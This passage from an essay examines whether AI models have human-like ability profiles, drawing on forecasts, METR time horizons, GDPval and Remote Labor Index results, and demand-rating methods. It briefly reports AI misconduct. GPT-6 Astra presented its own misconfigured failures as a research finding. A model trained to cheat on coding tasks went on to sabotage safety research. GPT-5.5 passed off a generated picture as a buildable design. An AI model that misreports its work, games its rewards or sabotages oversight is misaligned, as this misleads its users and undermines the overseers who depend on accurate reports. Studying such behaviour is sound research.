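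Reward training may also make some abilities more even. For example, o1-preview did about as well on the rare versions of several tasks as on the common ones, unlike GPT-4. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. Morris and colleagues suggest calculating the jaggedness index at different stages of a model's development, which would test directly whether the profile becomes more uneven when reward training begins.

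### Thinking that leaves no trace

Another possibility is that human text leaves out some of the thinking behind it. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) use the title phrase for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. When someone drafts a letter, notices that it sounds rude and starts again, the reader sees only the final version. A model trained on finished letters therefore gets few examples of people noticing such problems.

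One example is an app for practising chess endings in which the player can win in one move. Leading models from late 2025 could write the code for a board with movable pieces, but they most often filled it with invalid positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. A novice programmer might struggle with the board but would at least make sure the exercises worked. Claude Code's app had already loaded chess software that could have checked the positions, but Claude Code didn't use it for that.

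To support the proposal, Mineault and colleagues surveyed existing data and benchmarks. The large collections of brain recordings concentrate on vision and language, which the researchers think AI has largely mastered. The benchmarks that developers published with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 also barely covered functions such as metacognition and flexible thinking. This shows that developers rarely measure these functions, but models may still have them. The low metacognition scores in AwarenessBench are somewhat better evidence of a weakness, since they come from testing the models themselves.

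Humanity's First Exam fits poorly with this explanation. The classification Mineault and colleagues use lists visual perception among the abilities AI has mastered, yet most of the errors in the exam were visual. They can reply that the classification separates perception from understanding a scene and reasoning about it, where AI has made only partial progress. But counting mugs seems to require more perception than reasoning.

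One proposal is to train models on records of how people think, including eye movements, spoken commentary and brain activity. If the explanation is right, such data should reduce the gaps more than the same amount of ordinary text. In early studies, training audio and video models on brain activity improved their performance on some language and social tasks. The large collections needed for a proper test do not yet exist.

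### Weak vision

Researchers can test failures with pictures more directly. Beger and colleagues gave o3 the same grid puzzles as pictures and as numbers, and it did much worse with the pictures. The difference must therefore come from how the model handles the two kinds of input.

Similarly, Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before the answer helped much less on visual tasks than on tasks with text and symbols. This makes sense if the mistake happens before the reasoning starts. When a model has seen five mugs instead of four, more reasoning won't correct the number unless the model looks at the image again.

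Models may be weak at vision because they lose visual details when they have to turn a picture into something like words. BabyVision's emphasis on tasks that children do without language suggests this explanation. Its companion test, in which models answer by producing an image, may help to check it, although a model could also fail because it draws badly. The explanation doesn't cover failures in plain text, such as the car-wash question.

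## Forecasts that went wrong, too high and too low

Someone who expects language models to have a human pattern of abilities will tend to overestimate how long models will take to master tasks that people find hard, and underestimate how long they will take to master tasks that people find easy. Forecasters have erred in both directions. But a wrong forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster expected a human pattern, because someone who extends a trend from too few results can make the same forecast. So forecasters' reasons, where they gave any, matter as much as their figures.

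### School mathematics and exam questions

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of difficult high-school contest problems, and MMLU, the collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

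| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges forecasters had considered 90% likely. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to roughly double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. They expected 52% by June 2025, but Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, closed with a best score of 94.8% before 2025 began.

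Steinhardt reasoned partly from how hard the problems are for people. Even the forecast of 52% by 2025 had seemed surprisingly high to him, partly because models scored so low at the time and partly because most people would get less than half of the problems right. He later wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he and the experts he had talked to had underestimated progress.

The Hypermind forecasters' reasons are unknown, and they could have reached a low figure without thinking about people at all. The few published results came from models that answered without a chain of thought, and accuracy had risen only slowly as models grew. Low pay might also have made the forecasters careless, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. But a better-paid group with a good record, forecasting the score for 2026, gave only about a 25% chance of anything above 50%. (The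 50.3% result appeared on the very day of the deadline, so the 2022 miss would have been smaller a day earlier.)

The direction of three of the four errors fits how hard people find the tasks. The forecasts were too low for contest mathematics and professional exams, which people find hard, and too high for the last benchmark, whose alterations people barely notice. Video recognition is the exception. This is very weak evidence, because three or more matches out of four would happen by chance 31% of the time.

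### Hard programming problems

More recent forecasters could learn from the example of MATH but still guessed too low. In late 2025, a panel of AI experts predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a contest programming benchmark. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Under the question's rules, the final 2026 result can't be lower than that.

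A reader commented under the institute's article that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so it missed by only about three problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, and the question counts the best score of any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The forecast was probably too low, but one set of 15 problems can't show by how much.

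The institute reports forecasters' reasons for some of its questions but not for this one. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, had found that the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools, and called such problems "domains where expert humans still excel". A panellist might have reasoned that models would be slow to reach a level that few people reach, or might have assumed slow growth because scores were near zero.

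Collecting only the failures makes forecasters look worse than they are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The main exception was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters explained their forecasts only by saying that the benchmark was hard, without specifying whether they meant hard for people or for the models of the day.

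### From simple mistakes to research mathematics

Critics of language models often point to elementary mistakes, such as a model's failure in summer 2024 to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. A person who got that wrong would have no chance of doing research mathematics. Few people seem to have published the same conclusion about models as a dated forecast, so we have no particular forecaster to assess, but we can check whether such a forecast would have been right.

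Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the set's 48 research-level mathematics problems, or 31%. OpenAI had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, which might have given its model an unfair advantage, but the model solved five of those and ten of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. The mathematician Joel Hass, who had written one of the solved problems, suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too.

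A model nearly solved the benchmark soon afterward. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

Someone who predicted in 2024 that research mathematics was out of reach for language models would have been wrong within about two years. The prediction may have failed because comparing decimals never had much to do with proving theorems, or because developers fixed the elementary weakness before models gained the advanced skill. The second explanation would fit the human-profile assumption better. But models that solved olympiad problems were in use at the same time as models that failed the car-wash question, which suggests that not every elementary gap has to close first.

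### Professional tasks and whole projects

The opposite expectation is that a model that scores well on professional exams will soon do professional work. Newspaper coverage of GPT-4's bar exam result encouraged this expectation, though it also seldom comes with a date. Since 2025, researchers have tested models on samples of actual work instead of exams, and the results depend heavily on the kind of work they sample.

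OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which include reference files and require a product such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared the model's product with a professional's without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in nearly all sectors. OpenAI's own models went from winning about 10% of comparisons to about 35% in a year.

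Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and earned $200. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. GDPval's graders usually preferred GPT-5's work to that of human software developers, but GPT-5 met the RLI standard on 1.7% of the projects.

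Later models have done better. The newest published scores come from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

| Model | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 was based on only 218 of the projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. GDPval has no equally recent score to compare with these. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 6.2 points over its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to the benchmark, but does not give either model's score.

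The two benchmarks differ in subject as well as scale, so their results don't by themselves show that models can do professional tasks but not whole projects. GDPval's products are mostly documents, slides and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects need video editing or three-dimensional design. Length alone doesn't explain the low scores, because the models' success rate didn't fall as projects took people longer. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

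A low overall success rate would not surprise someone who expected a human pattern, since few lawyers could animate an advertisement. Failures within a single project are better evidence that the pattern is different. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model and an attractive picture of the finished room, which it had made separately with an image generator. A client who receives such a picture from an architect can safely assume that the architect also has a proper model. Other systems delivered a house whose design changed from one view to the next, a mistake that people who can draw a house well rarely make.

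The same mistake affected an automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace its human evaluators. The center adjusted the judge until it agreed with people about the older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. The center thinks the judge lacked the skill to open and inspect the files properly, so work that looked good on the surface could pass.

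Epoch AI tested models on something closer to a single job by giving them its own employees' tasks, such as planning experiments and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the standards on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next versions also fell short of the standard for employees.

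Epoch AI dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate it. This is sensible for an employer, but it leaves only tasks that models fail.

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would leave much of a job untested. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excludes freelance projects that require talking to the client.

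Other evidence suggests that progress on work tasks is less erratic than these examples imply. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate models on more than 6,000 tasks and found that abilities mostly improved gradually and broadly. The researchers chose text tasks that a language model could plausibly address, which leaves out most video and design work. A forecaster could probably predict progress in office writing fairly well by extending the recent trend.

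### Developers who expected to be faster

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the clearest test of an optimistic forecast. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

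The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut.

Becker and colleagues didn't collect the experts' reasons, but the experts could simply have assumed that the result would be similar to those of earlier experiments, which had found time savings of 21% and 56% on programming tasks. Those tasks were artificial, whereas the projects in the trial averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers reported that the AI lacked knowledge they had never written down, and they accepted less than 44% of what it produced.

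The human-profile assumption might even have helped here. A talented new colleague would also have struggled with a million lines of unfamiliar code, and an experienced developer might well have finished sooner by working alone than by explaining it all. Forecasters who predicted a large time saving must have either expected the AI to do better than that colleague or overlooked how much the newcomer would not know.

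After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. By then they were misjudging their own past working hours, rather than predicting from exam scores or the AI's performance on other tasks. They estimated reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so the error was specifically about the AI's effect.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these estimates of how AI changed the time taken:

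| Developers | Change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new data unreliable. Many developers refused to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks most likely to benefit, and METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. It believes AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but can't say how much more.

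Developers did seem to have some idea of which tasks AI would help with most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, estimates the time saved at 6% overall and 12% on the tasks where developers had expected the most help. If users can pick the tasks where AI helps most, trials that assign AI at random will understate how much it helps them.

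### The order in which abilities arrive

A forecaster can be wrong about speed and right about sequence. If models acquired abilities in the human order, only faster than expected, the human-profile assumption would still be a good guide to what comes next. The best record of an expected sequence comes from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. For Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated in 2016 when AI would outperform people at various activities:

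| Activity | Year with an even chance |
|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 |
| Writing high-school essays | 2026 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 |
| Working in retail | 2031 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 |

This order roughly follows how much talent or training a person needs for each task, with essays before bestsellers and driving before surgery. Translation is an exception, because people need years to learn a language well but translation programs were already widely used by 2016.

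Most of these dates haven't arrived yet, so only part of the predicted order can be checked. AI could write a high-school essay earlier than forecast. In 2023, GPT-4's bar exam essays were about as good as a typical July candidate's, if the disputed marks are right, and a high-school essay is easier. The researchers expected AI to drive trucks only a year after it could write essays, but that did not happen.

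The survey also asked when machines would be able to replace whole occupations, and the researchers put their own near the end. Depending on where they had studied, they expected it to take 10 to 20 years for retail salespeople and 80 to 124 years for AI researchers. Machines can't yet replace either, but a gap of 60 years or more already looks doubtful. A large part of AI research is programming, one of the models' strongest skills. Handling goods in a shop requires a robot, and models are improving at that too. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Models may therefore catch up quickly at physical work as well.

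Later surveys show that researchers changed their forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019 they expected an AI-written bestseller by 2034, 15 years sooner than the date Grace and colleagues had published. (*Forecasting AI Progress* gives the earlier date as 2059, which would make the change 25 years.) The paper suggests that new language models were the reason. This would make sense if researchers had first judged the task by how few people can write a bestseller, and later by what the new models were good at. But they also became more optimistic about AI assembling any LEGO set, which is easy for people and involves no writing.

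*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of 32 milestones and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Because the dates moved in both directions, the researchers seem to have revised the order in which they expected the milestones to be reached, as well as the overall pace. Some of the movement may be noise, because different people answered each survey.

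These surveys can't show that the errors came from judging tasks by how hard they are for people, since researchers gave dates for the milestones but not their reasons. The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues got a forecast of 45 years when they asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years when they asked when every occupation could be automated, which is logically almost the same question. Given that gap, a one-year difference between essay writing and truck driving is too small to be meaningful. The differences of several decades between retail work, surgery and AI research are more informative, and there the jobs with the longest human training do come last.

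### Gaps as ceilings and peaks as floors

Forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high can both come from the single scale of ability that Dreyfuss and Raux describe. Number some tasks from 1 to 10 by how hard people find them, and suppose that a person can do every task up to their ability *a* and none above it. One observation then settles a great deal:

- If the person fails task *n*, then *a* < *n*, and they will fail everything harder. The failure is a ceiling.
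- If the person solves task *n*, then *a* ≥ *n*, and they can do everything easier. The success is a floor.

These rules work well enough for people, but they contradict each other when a model fails task 2, the car wash, and solves task 9, an olympiad problem. Its ability would have to be both below 2 and at least 9. An observer who still wants to describe ability with a single number has to discard one of the results. A sceptic who dismisses the olympiad solution and an enthusiast who dismisses the car-wash answer will make opposite forecasts from the same two results.

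Sceptics will put off preparing for abilities that may be close, and may never try the model on the hard tasks it does well. Gaps can also close within months, as on ARC-AGI-3, so a failure may not even predict how the next model will do on the same task. Enthusiasts hand over easy work without checking it, and a client, for example, gets a picture of a bathroom that looks good but can't be built.

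Both rules are sound only when one task is a step in the other. A model that misreads positions in a picture will have trouble with any job that starts from a scanned floor plan, however good its geometry is. A model that has written a long working program can write a short loop, because the program was full of them. Teachers usually arrange a syllabus so that hard tasks include the easier ones as steps. People who learned that way can assume that a harder task always includes the easier one, but proving a theorem doesn't involve working out how to get a car washed.

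## What predicts a model's success, and how far human difficulty helps

Human difficulty can predict a model's success quite well within one kind of work, but forecasters went wrong when they put every task on a single scale. The best evidence for using human difficulty comes from METR, which estimates a model's chance of completing a software task from the time the task takes a skilled person.

### The time horizon

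Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script (a kind of small program) from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks while being timed, and each model attempted each task about eight times.

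A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which it has an even chance of success. (It is not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.) METR finds it by fitting a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic function of the logarithm of *t*, so going from one minute to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

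On the original set of tasks, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a figure its researcher David Rein explains in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. At 80% success the odds of failure are 1 to 4, so (27/289)^β must equal 1/4, which gives

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

The rest of the curve follows from these two numbers:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
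|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The odds of failure rise gradually, by a factor of about 1.5 for each doubling of the human time, so Opus 4.5 should fail about 5% of two-minute tasks. That is more than we would expect from a programmer who could finish half of all five-hour jobs, but the human testers also failed about 5% of their attempts at the shortest tasks (13 of 249).

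Failures on easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon. When METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve stayed high for longer and then dropped more steeply. Someone who wants to rely on a model should therefore look at the 80% horizon as well.

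### How much human time explains

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) calls the time a task takes humans "strongly predictive" of models' success. The logarithm of that time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in success rate, averaged over all the models.

The relationship is weaker for a single model on a single task. Averaging over models removes the peculiarities of each, and the tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, so almost any measure of size would separate the shortest tasks from those that take a day.

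*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human times are also of very little help to a user deciding whether to give a model a 5-minute or a 20-minute job.

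Human time also doesn't predict which tasks of a given length a model will fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. A predicted success rate of 50% is therefore roughly right for the group as a whole but badly wrong for most of the tasks in it.

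The time a task takes humans may predict a model's success mainly because longer tasks have more steps, and each step is another chance for a person or a machine to go wrong. METR observes that models often have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any one of them. If this explanation is right, the time horizon can predict success well even if a model's abilities aren't correlated the way a person's are.

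The number of steps in a task can't fully explain a model's success, however. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. If it made fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, but it was 27. Tasks that take humans the same amount of time must vary greatly in difficulty for the model, as GPT-5's results suggest.

### Other kinds of work and other people's times

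METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other benchmarks. For the leading models of early 2025, horizons in programming, contest mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast.

With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 100-minute horizon in programming should complete about 80% of programming tasks that take a person ten minutes. If its horizon for operating a computer is 2 minutes, it should complete only 28% of computer-use tasks that take a person the same time. These figures are old, and computer use may have improved since, but they show why a horizon from one kind of work can't be applied to another.

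Measures that resemble the time a task takes a human can fail to predict a model's success. The length of a video hardly affected how well models answered questions about it, perhaps because a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. The price of a freelance programming job did not significantly predict whether o1 could do it, which surprised METR because the jobs seemed to require skills similar to those in its own tasks.

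How well human time predicts a model's success also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The models' success rate matched the prediction from the contractors' times but fell below the one from the maintainers' times. So the right comparison is with a competent newcomer, and experts who go by their own working time will expect too much of the model. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human testers were a very small and biased sample. METR's analysis found that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so the estimated length can be far off when only one person did the task.

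The estimates are least certain for the strongest models, because these solve nearly every task METR gives them. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its mid-2026 task set. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even estimates of moderate horizons can change when the tasks do. After METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, its estimate rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and by 55% for GPT-5.

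METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program has to be able to mark them. After accounting for task length, models did worse on what Kwa and colleagues call messier tasks, such as those where the solver has to seek out information that nobody has pointed to. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker where the work needed judgement. For example, METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed useful.

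In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is evidence against extending the trend to other work, and weaker evidence against METR's measurements, which cover a particular set of tasks.

Even where the method works, it assumes little about human abilities. METR gets *h* and β from the model's successes and failures, and uses human time only to order the tasks. No one could tell from the human times alone where a new model belonged on the scale or how steeply its success would fall.

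### Likeness of manner and likeness of ability

Some researchers have argued that language models behave similarly to people. An ambitious example is Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in tasks such as gambling games and memory tests.

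The researchers then tested Centaur on predicting the choices of people whose records it had not been trained on. In nearly every experiment, it did better than psychologists' specialised models. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with flying carpets.

Critics replied that a system can predict people's choices without working like a person. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a short-term memory test. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the experiments' instructions with misleading ones. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did, which suggests that it was relying on patterns in the records more than on the instructions.

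Centaur predicts human behaviour in experiments like these, as Binz and colleagues intended, but the memory test shows that this implies little about its abilities. Its human-like gambling gave no reason to expect that it could remember 256 digits.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) argues more broadly that, to predict human writing, a model has to predict what all sorts of people and fictional characters would say next. Later training picks out and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and users talk to that character. This would explain why a chatbot apologises, jokes or sounds offended as a person would.

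In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to cheat on programming tasks, and the model also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to programming, such as sabotaging safety research. Anthropic's explanation is that the training changed the assistant's character, because a person who cheats may well be malicious in other ways. The wider bad behaviour did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, because cheating on request does not suggest malice.

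Here the inference that "people who do A also do B" gave roughly the right answer for a model. But A and B were both matters of character, which a model can learn from text about people. Ability is different, because a model may reproduce a careful accountant's tone, and assurance that the figures are right, without adding them up correctly. Similarly, a novelist can write a surgeon who is calm, precise and convincing about an operation that the novelist couldn't perform.

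Our knowledge of people gives us a reasonable first guess at how a chatbot will respond to rudeness, flattery or a request for sympathy, but it's a poor guide to whether the chatbot can count the days in a notice period. A chatbot's humanlike manner nevertheless encourages people to assume it has humanlike abilities, as when participants overused an AI that Dreyfuss and Raux had named Morgan.

### Rating what each task demands

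Instead of using one scale of difficulty, evaluators can use many and find the model's level on each. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics for this. Eleven cover broad abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how much of it there is. Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the task makes no such demand, up to 5 and above, with examples of each.

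The procedure takes a model's results on a large set of questions and turns them into a profile:

1. A language model applies the rubrics to every question, and people check a sample of its ratings. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way, which gave 289,944 ratings.
2. The model under test answers the questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot the model's success against the level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds about half the time.
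4. To predict the result on a new question, they rate its demands and compare them with the model's abilities.

They give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, so a single scale would predict success. The profile predicts failure, because the second demand is 4 and the model's ability on that scale is 2. The profile also shows what would have to change for the model to succeed.

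Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to turn a question's ratings into a probability that a model would answer it correctly. Across 15 language models, the program predicted results better than programs that used the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on. Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, reported that it was about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model. That accuracy should be compared with each model's success rate, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that gets 80% of questions right.

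The unusualness scale accounts for task probability, which a measure of human difficulty would leave out. The volume scale distinguishes a hard question from a set of easy ones. Ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, require no more skill at arithmetic than one, but they give a model ten chances to make a mistake. Another rating covers how hard the answer is to guess, because lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can make a model look more able than it is.

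The scales still draw heavily on human psychology. Zhou and colleagues adapted a list of abilities inspired partly by research on people and other animals, and kept only those that seemed to make sense for language models. They left out "working memory" and "processing speed", for example, which are standard in tests of people but which they considered not very informative about machines.

The method uses human concepts to describe abilities, but it doesn't assume that a model has a human profile. A model can be at level 5 in knowledge of law and level 1 in reasoning about space, and the method measures each from the model's own answers. It does assume that questions rated higher on a scale are harder for the model. That assumption can fail, as it did for Bhatia's small model, which solved scrambled boards of the 15 puzzle but not boards one move from the end. A sensible rater would give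 the nearly finished board the lower demand, so the method would wrongly predict that the model would find it easier.

### Predicting failures from past failures

An assessor is a program that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, before the model has seen it. The statistical program that Zhou and colleagues trained is one kind. Another kind learns directly from the text of questions and a record of which ones the model got right or wrong, without a list of abilities. It relies on no assumptions about people, so it could in principle detect that a model fails whenever the answer is an odd number.

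However, such an assessor learns whatever happens to separate right from wrong answers in its record. Those patterns may not hold for a new kind of task, and they are hard to identify. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the predictions of such assessors worsened the most on new tasks. Concepts from human psychology may therefore be useful for prediction even when human levels of ability are not.

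*PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark that evaluates a language model and an assessor as a pair. It includes models' results on individual questions and some basic assessors for others to improve on. A pair can do well because the model is accurate, because its mistakes are easy to foresee, or both.

To see why the second matters, consider two invented models that each answer 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
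|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers the assessor flags | 10 | 190 |
| Right answers the assessor flags | 90 | 60 |
| Answers left after removing flagged ones | 900 | 750 |
| Wrong answers among those left | 90 (10%) | 10 (1.3%) |

Model A makes half as many mistakes as Model B, but its assessor predicts them no better than chance. Model B's assessor flags nearly all of its mistakes. A firm that can send the flagged questions to its staff would do better with Model B, even though a benchmark that reports only accuracy would rank Model A higher.

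An assessor's prediction, unlike the model's own confidence, is available before the model starts to answer. A firm could therefore use an assessor to send each question to the model or person most likely to get it right. But an assessor describes the model whose results it was trained on, so a new model needs a new set of results.

### Profiles for workplace tasks

Employers don't usually have thousands of marked examples of their own work, so *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) combines demand ratings with a questionnaire.

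The researchers started from 18 basic capabilities that employers take for granted in adults, such as planning, language and social understanding, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate how much of each a question requires. The two models disagreed so much about two of the capabilities that the researchers dropped them. Many of the remaining 16 nearly always occurred together, so they merged the 16 into eight. They then used six AI systems' results on about 19,500 questions to estimate each system's level on the eight capabilities.

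The six systems had very similar profiles. They were strongest in semantic memory (knowledge of facts), language and social cognition, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. The best of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from the others mainly in planning and in combining information. By the time the report came out in August 2026, none of the six was among the leading models.

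The size of these differences depends heavily on the statistical method. The systems correctly answered 59.0% of the questions that require semantic memory and 56.8% of those that require instrumental reasoning (reasoning about how to use things). Yet their estimated levels were 5.59 for semantic memory and 1.22 for instrumental reasoning, on a scale where the hardest questions in the set are at level 4. Nearly every question requires both capabilities, so the method must use small differences in the pattern of answers to attribute each failure to one or the other.

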